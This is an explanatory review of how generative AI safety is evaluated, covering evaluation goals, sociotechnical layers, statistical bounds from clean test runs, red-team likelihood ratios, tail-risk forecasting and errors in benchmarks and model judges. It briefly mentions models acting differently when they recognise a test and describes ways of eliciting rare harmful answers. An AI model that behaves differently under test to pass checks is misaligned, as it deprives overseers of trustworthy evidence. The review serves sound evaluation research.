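# Choosing Evaluation Methods for Generative AI Safety: Goals, Evidence and Gaps

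## What safety evaluations are for and how they are designed

Safety evaluation of generative AI measures the harm that AI systems cause or could cause. Developers evaluate their systems while building them and again before release. Regulators, auditors and academic researchers also evaluate these systems, often to answer different questions. Methods range from multiple-choice tests that software marks in minutes to studies of how hospital staff use a product on the ward.

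It is important to match the evaluation method to the question. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) observes that static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, have worked well for giving researchers a shared direction. Companies and public bodies now also rely on them for decisions about release, marketing, procurement and policy. A score that is useful for guiding research can still be poor evidence that a hospital should buy the product.

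### The basic terms

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video. A program that drafts emails is generative, but a spam filter is not, because it only sorts existing emails. According to a UK government glossary, the most popular systems produce text and images from a written prompt.

A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the model plus whatever a developer puts around it, such as filters, tools, standing instructions and an interface. Adding a filter that blocks violent pictures changes the system but not the model. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) counts even a bare pre-trained model as an "AI system", and *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to finished applications,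 so readers of a result have to check what the evaluators tested.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a harm is damage that somebody suffers. If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine, that fault is a hazard, and a child falling ill after a parent follows the advice is a harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so the same chatbot poses a small risk when a pharmacist checks each answer and a much larger one when parents consult it alone. Rauh and colleagues would also want to know how the harm affects different groups of people, which a single figure for risk doesn't show. Official usage can be broader. The UK government glossary defines risk as any "situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts" and reserves "threat" for cases involving a malicious actor.

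Bias, toxicity and truthfulness are constructs, abstract properties that nobody can observe directly. An evaluator has to choose something countable to stand for the construct, which researchers call operationalisation. Validity is the degree to which the result supports a claim about the construct. For example, one test of harmful stereotyping measured how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words, but Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 that some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". The test still measured word associations well, but the innocuous pairs made it a much less valid measure of harmful stereotyping.

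### Exploratory and directed evaluation

Exploratory evaluation is open-ended probing. For example, researchers concerned about eating disorders might ask a chatbot many kinds of questions and look for patterns in the replies, including bad advice given in response to innocent questions. Researchers might also watch how people use a product, which often differs from what its designers expected, or map the clusters in a training set to see which groups of people are missing from it. This work identifies possible problems to investigate further, rather than testing a hypothesis or measuring how often a problem occurs.

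Directed evaluation starts from a target and follows a sequence of steps that Rauh and colleagues set out. If the target is gender bias in an image generator, the evaluators turn it into a metric, perhaps the share of pictures of nurses that show a woman, and measure it on a sample of outputs. They then judge the result against a standard, which the measurement does not determine. The same share could be acceptable if the pictures should mirror the actual workforce, but biased if they should show men and women equally often.

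Developers can also keep using a metric after the original reason for it no longer applies. Winogender and WinoBias, two benchmarks from 2018, tested only whether language-processing software relies on gender stereotypes about occupations when it works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them as general tests of bias in large language models. Weidinger and colleagues recount in the 2023 paper that prominent bias tests for image generators then covered gender and occupation as well. Such tests don't detect bias by age, religion or disability.

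The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University divides the move from target to metric into a concern, an outcome that would confirm it, and a factor that evaluators can measure. The concern might be that a model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. One relevant outcome is that the model writes technically sound protocols for dangerous agents, which a biology benchmark can partly measure. Another is that the model improves an attacker's planning, which evaluators could measure by timing how long people take to draw up a plan with and without it. Since nobody carries out an attack, both measures are proxies for the risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes the same progression in general terms, from the risk scenario to the goal of the evaluation to the technical details.

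### Goals and the claims they need

An evaluation goal is the question or decision that an evaluation should inform. The field has no agreed list of goals. Rauh and colleagues name assurance, guidance for development, and the exposure of trade-offs between values. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) identifies six research traditions, each with its own questions and methods. These traditions have often developed in isolation and with conflicting vocabularies. If we sort evaluations by the kind of claim the result has to support, seven goals cover most of them.

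| Goal | Typical question | Claim that the result must support |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding development | Is the new version less toxic than the old one? | One version does better than another on the same test |
| Finding unknown failures | Can anyone get the system to reveal private data? | At least one way to do it exists |
| Bounding a dangerous capability | Could the model carry out a serious cyberattack? | The model cannot exceed a stated level, even after determined attempts to bring the ability out |
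| Estimating how often harm occurs | What share of medical answers is dangerously wrong? | A rate, for a known range of uses |
| Estimating effects on people | Do users come to believe more falsehoods? | People end up differently from how they would have without the system |
| Explaining behaviour | Why does the model refuse one request and grant another like it? | An identified cause produces the behaviour |
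| Assurance | May the hospital switch the system on? | The system is safe enough for a stated use |

Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for another. A red teamer, someone who searches for inputs that make a system fail, needs only one success to prove that a failure exists, but finding nothing after a month of searching does not prove that there are no failures. Even a thousand attacks would not show how often the system causes harm in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not behave like attackers.

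Evaluations establish lower bounds on capability more reliably than upper bounds. When a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much. But a failure may be due to a poor prompt or a missing tool, so an upper bound is only as reliable as the elicitation, which is the evaluators' effort to bring out the model's abilities.

A model's capability, or what it can do, is also distinct from its propensity, or what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended from what it enables an actor to accomplish. A model that follows instructions can help a criminal, and one that ignores them can still be harmless. Unintended behavior and dangerous capabilities can also compound each other, as CSIS thinks they did in the 2026 incident involving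 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that an assessment of cyber risk must cover a model's capabilities, whether attackers would adopt it, and how much damage they could do with it. When they tested the leading models of the time on realistic cyber-assistance tasks, the models complied at high rates and answered with moderate accuracy. Testing only refusals would have made these models look more alarming than testing only accuracy, and neither test would have shown how much a real attacker would gain from using them.

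The sharpest conflict is between development and assurance. Developers who repeatedly track a metric start to optimize their model for it, and under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) conclude that evaluators should keep assurance tests hidden from developers, and that different people should build and test the system. This is somewhat less convenient for developers, who can't learn from the specific test items their system failed.

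A commentary from CREST, Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, matches four methods with four goals. In its scheme, benchmarks are for "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly making small adjustments to a model to raise its score. Red teaming is for searching for likely failure modes. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, is for understanding a model's inner workings. Sociotechnical approaches, which take users and surroundings into account, are for assurance.

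CREST credits the pairing of goals with methods to "Weidinger et al." and cites their 2023 paper, but the pairing is not there. Scattered passages in that paper connect benchmarks with hill-climbing, and adversarial testing with failure modes. However, the paper does not discuss mechanistic interpretability or set out a scheme that matches goals to methods. The 2025 paper by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues calls for a range of approaches to suit different evaluation goals, but it has no such scheme either. The pairing should be attributed to CREST unless it comes from a talk or another text that CREST does not list.

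It is adequate as an introduction. It is weakest on assurance, where it could give the impression that attention to context is enough. The 2023 paper has further requirements.

### Three layers

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) borrow an argument from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to judge the safety of a whole process by assessing each part and adding up the results. This method fails once people and software interact with much freedom, because accidents then arise from combinations in which no single part has failed. They argue by analogy that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether an AI system is safe. They therefore sort evaluations into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last.

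Evaluators at the capability layer examine a system's outputs and technical components. They may count factual errors, check whether quality drops when prompts are in another language, inspect the training data, or measure how much energy the model uses per query. Most published evaluations are at this layer. Their results can give early warning of harm, but they don't show who will use the system or for what.

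Evaluations at the human interaction layer always involve people. Evaluators ask whether the system works for different groups of users, whether users trust it more than they should, and how repeated use affects them. A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause, but to learn how clinicians use a tool under pressure, evaluators have to study them in the hospital.

The systemic impact layer concerns institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Some effects are too small to detect in any one conversation. Others exist only in the aggregate. For example, if many writers rely on the same model, their work may grow more alike, which no study of a single user would reveal. Evaluators use pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts to study these effects, and must accept very noisy results.

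Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and studies of comparable technologies can give a first idea of systemic effects before release. The layers also overlap. When a red teamer extracts a forbidden answer, the answer is evidence about capability, and the time and skill it took are evidence about human interaction because they indicate how hard it would be for a real wrongdoer to do the same.

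### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023 an AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter and led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon. The US stock market briefly dipped. This required a false image, people who believed it, and channels that spread it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues use misinformation to show how one risk requires different kinds of measurement. Evaluators can measure accuracy from the outputs, believability through studies with people, and spread by examining the wider system.

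Accuracy is the easiest to evaluate automatically. Evaluators can compare a model's statements with a reference such as Wikipedia, or check whether each statement has a source. TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark, consists of open-ended questions that a model may answer with falsehoods learned from human writing. All these methods work less well when knowledge is still changing, as it was during the Covid-19 pandemic, and checking that a source exists does not show that it is reliable.

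Weidinger and colleagues explain in the case study appended to the 2023 paper that an output's accuracy is a poor measure of its ability to mislead. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody, while a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool many people. Evaluators have tried to measure believability from the outputs alone, using automatic scores for how closely a generated image resembles real ones, but critics have found that these scores match human perception poorly.

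Testing whether people believe AI-generated content therefore requires human participants. Researchers show them real and synthetic material and record whether they can tell which is which, or measure their opinions before and after exposure. Several studies from 2023 or earlier found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Studies with people can also show when a remedy has unintended effects. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that warning labels on some false stories made readers more inclined to believe unlabeled stories. Researchers would have to test whether labels on AI-generated content have the same side effect, because they could not determine this by inspecting the model's outputs.

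Evaluators can measure how far misinformation spreads through a society only after a system is released. They could adapt the method of a 2020 study by Allen and colleagues, who used nationally representative samples of what Americans read and watched to estimate how much of it was fake news. They could also track public trust in the media over time, or activity on sites where people share knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Trust and online habits change for many reasons besides AI, which is the main difficulty at the systemic layer, and comparisons like this help address it.

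Accuracy and the number of people misled can rank systems differently. A system that rarely errs might mislead more people than one that errs often if its users have stopped checking its output. An evaluator who had only accuracy figures would then rank the two systems in the wrong order.

### Seven design choices

The choice of a layer still leaves most of a study's design open. Dow, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design*, ask the evaluator to fix two things before making seven other choices: the concept, such as reasoning ability or stereotyping, and the object, which may be a model, a system or a component. They cite a warning from the US standards agency NIST that measurements early in development may differ from later ones, for instance once a model has become part of a system.

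| Dimension | What the evaluator decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation setting | Where the study takes place | Computer lab, wet lab, field test, live product |
| Task type | What the task demands | Multiple-choice questions, open-ended task, help with a real-world action |
| Input source | Who or what supplies the inputs | Evaluator, user, expert, another AI |
| Interaction style | How the exchange runs | One prompt and one reply, or a continuing exchange |
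| Duration | How long the study lasts | One session, a longer period, repeated observation over time |
| Metric type | What sort of number comes out | Incidence of an event, performance, feasibility, or any of these relative to a comparison group |
| Scoring method | Who or what scores the outputs or behaviour | Software, human expert |

Dow and colleagues illustrate the scheme with fairness. If the concept is output that stereotypes a social group, a single-session laboratory study with inputs from a variety of sources may be enough. Stereotyping output can also reinforce unjust social hierarchies, but this effect is not visible in a single reply. To evaluate it, they suggest long-term field tests in which people supply their own inputs and go back and forth with the system.

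They leave the remaining three choices open, and those could easily differ too. In the laboratory study, the task could be a set of open-ended prompts and the metric an incidence, the share of outputs that contain a stereotype, scored by trained annotators or software. The field study might use a real task, such as shortlisting staff for promotion. Its metric would have to be relative, comparing offices that use the system with offices that do not, and the scoring would cover managers' decisions rather than the system's outputs. A company could call either study a fairness evaluation, but if it ran only the laboratory study and found no problem, it would learn almost nothing about the system's effect on promotions.

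The scheme can also be used to compare finished studies, and Dow and colleagues apply it to three evaluations of biological threats. They acknowledge that their list of seven dimensions is incomplete, and they worry that it could make evaluation design look simpler than it is. They have not yet explained what an evaluator can and cannot learn from each design choice. The dimensions also do not cover who built the test.

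*Eval Factsheets* (2025) fills part of that gap with a scheme for documenting evaluations under five headings: context (who created the evaluation, and when), scope, structure, method, and alignment (reliability, validity and robustness). Under the seven dimensions, a test that a developer wrote and trained against could look identical to one that an outside body had kept secret. The context heading would at least show who wrote each test, which may matter more for a release decision than the number of turns in the exchange.

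## How much a test result can prove

One failure proves that a system can fail, but a test with no failures doesn't prove that it never will. If a medical chatbot gives no dangerous answer in 520 tries, its failure rate may be zero or too low to show up in that many tries. The result still puts an upper bound on that rate.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose that each test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, all 520 tests in a run would pass only 0.5% of the time, so evaluators who see no failures in 520 tests can more or less rule out that rate. They can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because all 520 tests would then pass 59% of the time.

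The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Medical statisticians have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s for drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety benchmarks. Kaur works in the research group of APIsec, a security vendor, but the mathematics is easy to check.

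AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs on it, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.57%. At that rate, a million conversations like those in the test would contain about 5,700 failures. A developer who reports only that the model produced no harmful outputs omits this bound. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

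Better reporting takes almost no extra work. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check of an automated evaluator that found no false alarms among 20 components. The paper reports this as a false-alarm rate below 13.9%, within a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, and gives no guarantee for kinds of component outside the test.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

The bound does not show how much more confident anyone should be after a clean result. For that, evaluators can compare two hypotheses about the failure rate, a higher rate p1 and a lower rate p0. The probability of a clean run is (1 − p1)^n under the higher rate and (1 − p0)^n under the lower one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

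[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, suppose a model used to fail on 1% of harmful requests and its developer claims to have halved the rate. Each clean test multiplies the odds on the old rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Halving the odds takes 138 clean tests, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. After those 458 tests, someone who began with even odds would put the probability of the old rate at about 9%.

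The same test is much less informative about rarer failures. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 tests gives a ratio of 0.77. Even odds would fall only to a probability of 44% for the higher rate, which is hardly worth the cost of the test. When failures are ten times rarer, evaluators need about ten times as many tests:

| Rates compared | Clean tests to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
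|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The column to use depends on the decision. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only once the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to 100. A regulator who starts from even odds therefore needs the last column. Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as a practical limit. With that many tests, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%.

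The ratio also depends heavily on which two rates are compared. Evaluators can claim that 520 clean tests cut the odds of a 1% rate 186-fold if they compare it with a perfectly safe model, but only 14-fold if they compare it with a rate of 0.5%. A likelihood ratio therefore means little unless the evaluators report both rates.

By the same formula, a single failure can favor the lower of two failure rates. Exactly one failure in n tests gives a ratio of (p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n − 1). For 1% against 0.5% and 520 tests, this is 0.15, so a single failure makes the higher rate much less likely, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average. Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure at these rates, but this is easy to misread because both results favor the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, one failure in 520 tests multiplies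 the odds on the higher rate by 1.54.

### Red teams that beat every model

The calculation also works for red teaming if we replace the failure rates with success rates for the whole campaign. Let q1 be the probability that a red team succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it succeeds against a model with acceptable risk. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q1/q0, and an unsuccessful campaign multiplies them by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

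If the red team succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, both ratios equal 1, so neither a success nor a failure helps evaluators tell which kind they have. This could happen if the scoring rule counts vague or harmless answers as successes. A genuine success still proves that the attack works on this model, and the developer may want to fix that vulnerability, but it does not show that the model is worse than one considered safe.

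If a more discriminating red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (q1) and 10% of acceptable ones (q0), one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. Kaur made up the red team's success rates as an illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. Evaluators can estimate q1 by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, though the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. An attack success rate alone doesn't show how often the same campaign would succeed against unsafe or acceptable models.

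Trials are also easy to miscount. A red teamer who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous replies, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials.

### When trials are not independent

Benchmarks have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many prompts by varying a few templates. Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates, and all versions of a template pass or fail together. The evaluators have then run only 52 independent tests, and if no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

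Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, measured the effect of such clusters on ordinary capability benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper treats the questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole supply. The usual formula treats every question as an independent draw. Miller's correction adds a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster, which increases the standard error if the model tends to get both right or both wrong.

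DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its corrected standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The corrected error was 1.88 times the usual one for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction to every benchmark.

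Neither formula works when every test passes, because every score then equals the average and the standard error is zero. Such a run also contains no information about how strongly failures cluster. Evaluators can estimate the clustering from earlier models that did fail, or be cautious and count templates instead of prompts.

A language model's answers to the same question usually vary. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions, so five answers to each of 100 prompts are not 500 independent trials. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

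What a test result can prove depends on whether it counts prompts or answers, as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows. By Kaur's account, the company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. From this, one can estimate the share of prompts that can produce such an answer, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users would care more about the share of answers that are harmful, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't say how many were.

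Repeated sampling can also reveal failures that a single answer would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

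Such figures are very sensitive to mistakes by the model judge that scores the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests will seem to produce a harmful answer even if none does. A uniform error of this size can't explain the results, because when the same judge scored another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests. But the judge could be less reliable on some models' answers than on others, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors may distort their estimates.

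### From test items to real use

Even when test inputs are sampled independently, the result can bound the failure rate only for the kind of input sampled. If a model fails only on questions in Welsh and the benchmark contains none, a test with no failures gives no bound on the failure rate for Welsh questions.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the prompts' writers wanted to imitate people seeking harmful content. The comparison doesn't show how well the prompts imitate real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

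Harmful requests also make up only part of ordinary use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate for one type of request by that type's share of real conversations. They estimate that 0.14% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, contain hateful or toxic requests. A million conversations would contain about 1,400 such requests. If the model failed on 0.57% of them, it would give about eight harmful answers, rather than the 5,700 expected if that rate applied to every conversation. This estimate leaves out harmful answers to innocent questions, which a benchmark of harmful requests doesn't test.

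A developer with access to past conversations can use them as test inputs. OpenAI tests a new model before release by replaying earlier conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, far more than the 100,000 tests that Kaur treats as a practical limit. The paper's study of GPT-5.4 looked at behaviors whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

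This is good evidence that realistic inputs help, although predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself. OpenAI also left out conversations with file attachments. Even in 1.3 million conversations, a one-in-a-million failure would appear only about once.

A model can also pass every item on a test and still fail when users word the same requests differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings were not meant to get around the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. That is not the typical effect of rewording, but it shows that a refusal of one version may be very poor evidence about the others. Evaluators can test for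 this with reworded items and with kinds of attack that the developer has not seen.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A hundred queries might all lead to refusals when each is tried once, even though one has a failure probability of 1 in 50 and another 1 in 5,000. The pattern among the highest probabilities can help evaluators estimate the highest probability they would find among 100,000 queries.

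Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p, and calculate the share of queries that exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, implies that under fairly general conditions, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1 in 100,000.

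They tried this with requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

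The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. But they could badly mislead a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen once a year or several times a day.

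Most of the experiments also used a convenient proxy. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one exact sentence containing dangerous information, rather than checking for any useful instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled many answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In three-quarters of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

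Jones and colleagues tested the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, and a popular product handles far more queries than that range covers. They also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. Since the line depends on only ten points, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

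Angell and colleagues address the reliance on one exact sentence. They alter a model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sample answers from it, and use importance sampling to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

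They then used these estimates to forecast the worst result on unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. However, the queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which they divided at random into a test set and a simulated deployment, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both. This made the task easier than forecasting failures on new subjects.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviors from the model's answers alone. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, and searches among similar prompts for still more extreme ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold at each of four successive stages, the estimated probability of the final behavior is 1 in 10,000, although the search never has to find anything rarer than 1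 in 10 at any stage. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 queries, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues have so far applied the method to overly long, repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are much easier to score than dangerous advice. The prompts are strings of word fragments that software generates from random numbers, and few users would type anything like them. The researchers therefore offer the probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

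## Fixed test sets and automatic scoring

The calculations so far assume that every item tests the right thing and is scored correctly. But a benchmark with thousands of items can give a very precise score for something other than its stated construct, and scoring software can be consistently too strict or too lenient.

### From a construct to a single number

To make a benchmark, researchers define the construct, write items, collect responses, score them and combine the scores into a number. Each step can introduce a different kind of error. The steps are easy to follow in Contreras (2026), *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*. Contreras, who works for the evaluation software company Aymara, used its software to test 20 commercial models in ten areas of safety.

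The first error is a definition that doesn't match the concern. Aymara's process starts with a written policy for each area, and its policy on professional advice forbids medical or legal advice without a clear disclaimer, even if the advice is sound. That is reasonable for a company worried about liability, but a hospital worried about injured patients would want a different policy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well.

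Test prompts can misrepresent even a well-defined construct. Aymara's software wrote 25 prompts for each policy. For hate speech, Contreras gave it sample prompts to imitate, including one that asks for common stereotypes about different nationalities "from a historical perspective", which many history teachers would want a model to answer. The prompts also differ in difficulty between areas. Contreras told the software to make the prompts about sexual content more explicit and challenging, while a typical misinformation prompt asks whether 5G technology spreads COVID-19. A model may therefore score lower in one area only because the prompts there were harder.

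In the third step, collecting responses, settings can change the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared some of their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On four benchmarks with free-text answers, the two studies ranked the same models differently. HELM's prompts included a few worked examples, which showed the answer format. Desai and colleagues gave no examples, so some models began with an explanation and reached the 25-token limit before answering. On one of these benchmarks, Llama-2-70B gave no scorable answer to any item.

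The last step, averaging, can hide most of what the evaluators found. The 20 models in Contreras's study passed 95.7% of the misinformation prompts on average but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. Averaging the two gives 60%, which is far from both. Each area had 25 prompts, so a single prompt moves a model's score in that area by four percentage points, and a model that passed all 25 could still have a failure rate of 11%.

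### Multiple choice, exact match and model judges

Multiple-choice items are the easiest to score, because software only has to check which option the model picked. But picking an answer from a list differs from what users ask a model to do, and scoring becomes ambiguous when a model declines to choose. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they scored refusals as wrong answers. The resulting score therefore reflects both the model's knowledge and its refusals. Someone trying to put an upper bound on a dangerous capability could easily mistake those refusals for a lack of knowledge.

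Exact-match scoring accepts a model's answer only if it is identical to a reference text. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it for at least some items. It works well when there is one right answer and one way to write it, but it can go wrong, as it did in Desai and colleagues' version of the reasoning benchmark bAbI. The instructions told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not get these right, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

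Safety researchers have used a looser kind of text matching, in which software searches for set phrases, to detect refusals and harmful answers, but it performs badly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested such a detector alongside a model judge. The detector marked fewer than 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

A model judge reads the request, the response and a set of scoring instructions, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". It can score answers that no one could have written down in advance. Researchers usually check it against human annotators with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge in the study of surface forms reached 0.86 on unsafe answers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems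 that answer from retrieved documents, the judge reached 0.90 and 0.92 with two annotators, almost as high as the 0.94 the annotators reached with each other.

However, a model judge can match human labels in most cases and still give an inaccurate rate. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a model judge classified whether an agent's stored memories had caused an unsafe response. A human annotator checked 855 cases and agreed with the judge on 91% of them. But the judge counted 161 unsafe responses caused by memory, about twice the human's 81, because every disagreement was a false alarm by the judge.

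The size of this distortion depends on how common real violations are. If r is the true rate, s the share of real violations that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

In the memory study, s was 1 and f was about 10.3% (80 of 774 acceptable responses). A judge with the same error rates would give a reported rate of 11.2% for a model whose true rate was 1%. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 10.8%, and the developer might conclude that the fix had failed. Evaluators who know s and f from a human-labeled sample can solve the equation for r, but the correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the new responses.

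Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, compared several judges' verdicts with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and Fanar missed up to twenty violations for every false alarm. ChatGPT's errors were more often false alarms. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same prompts could therefore report quite different violation rates if they use different judges.

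Missing labels are another source of error. One judge in the human-rights study had a safety filter that blocked it from assessing violating responses more often than other responses. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. This would matter little if the blanks were random, but if the judge left the most harmful responses blank, the benchmark would undercount the worst failures.

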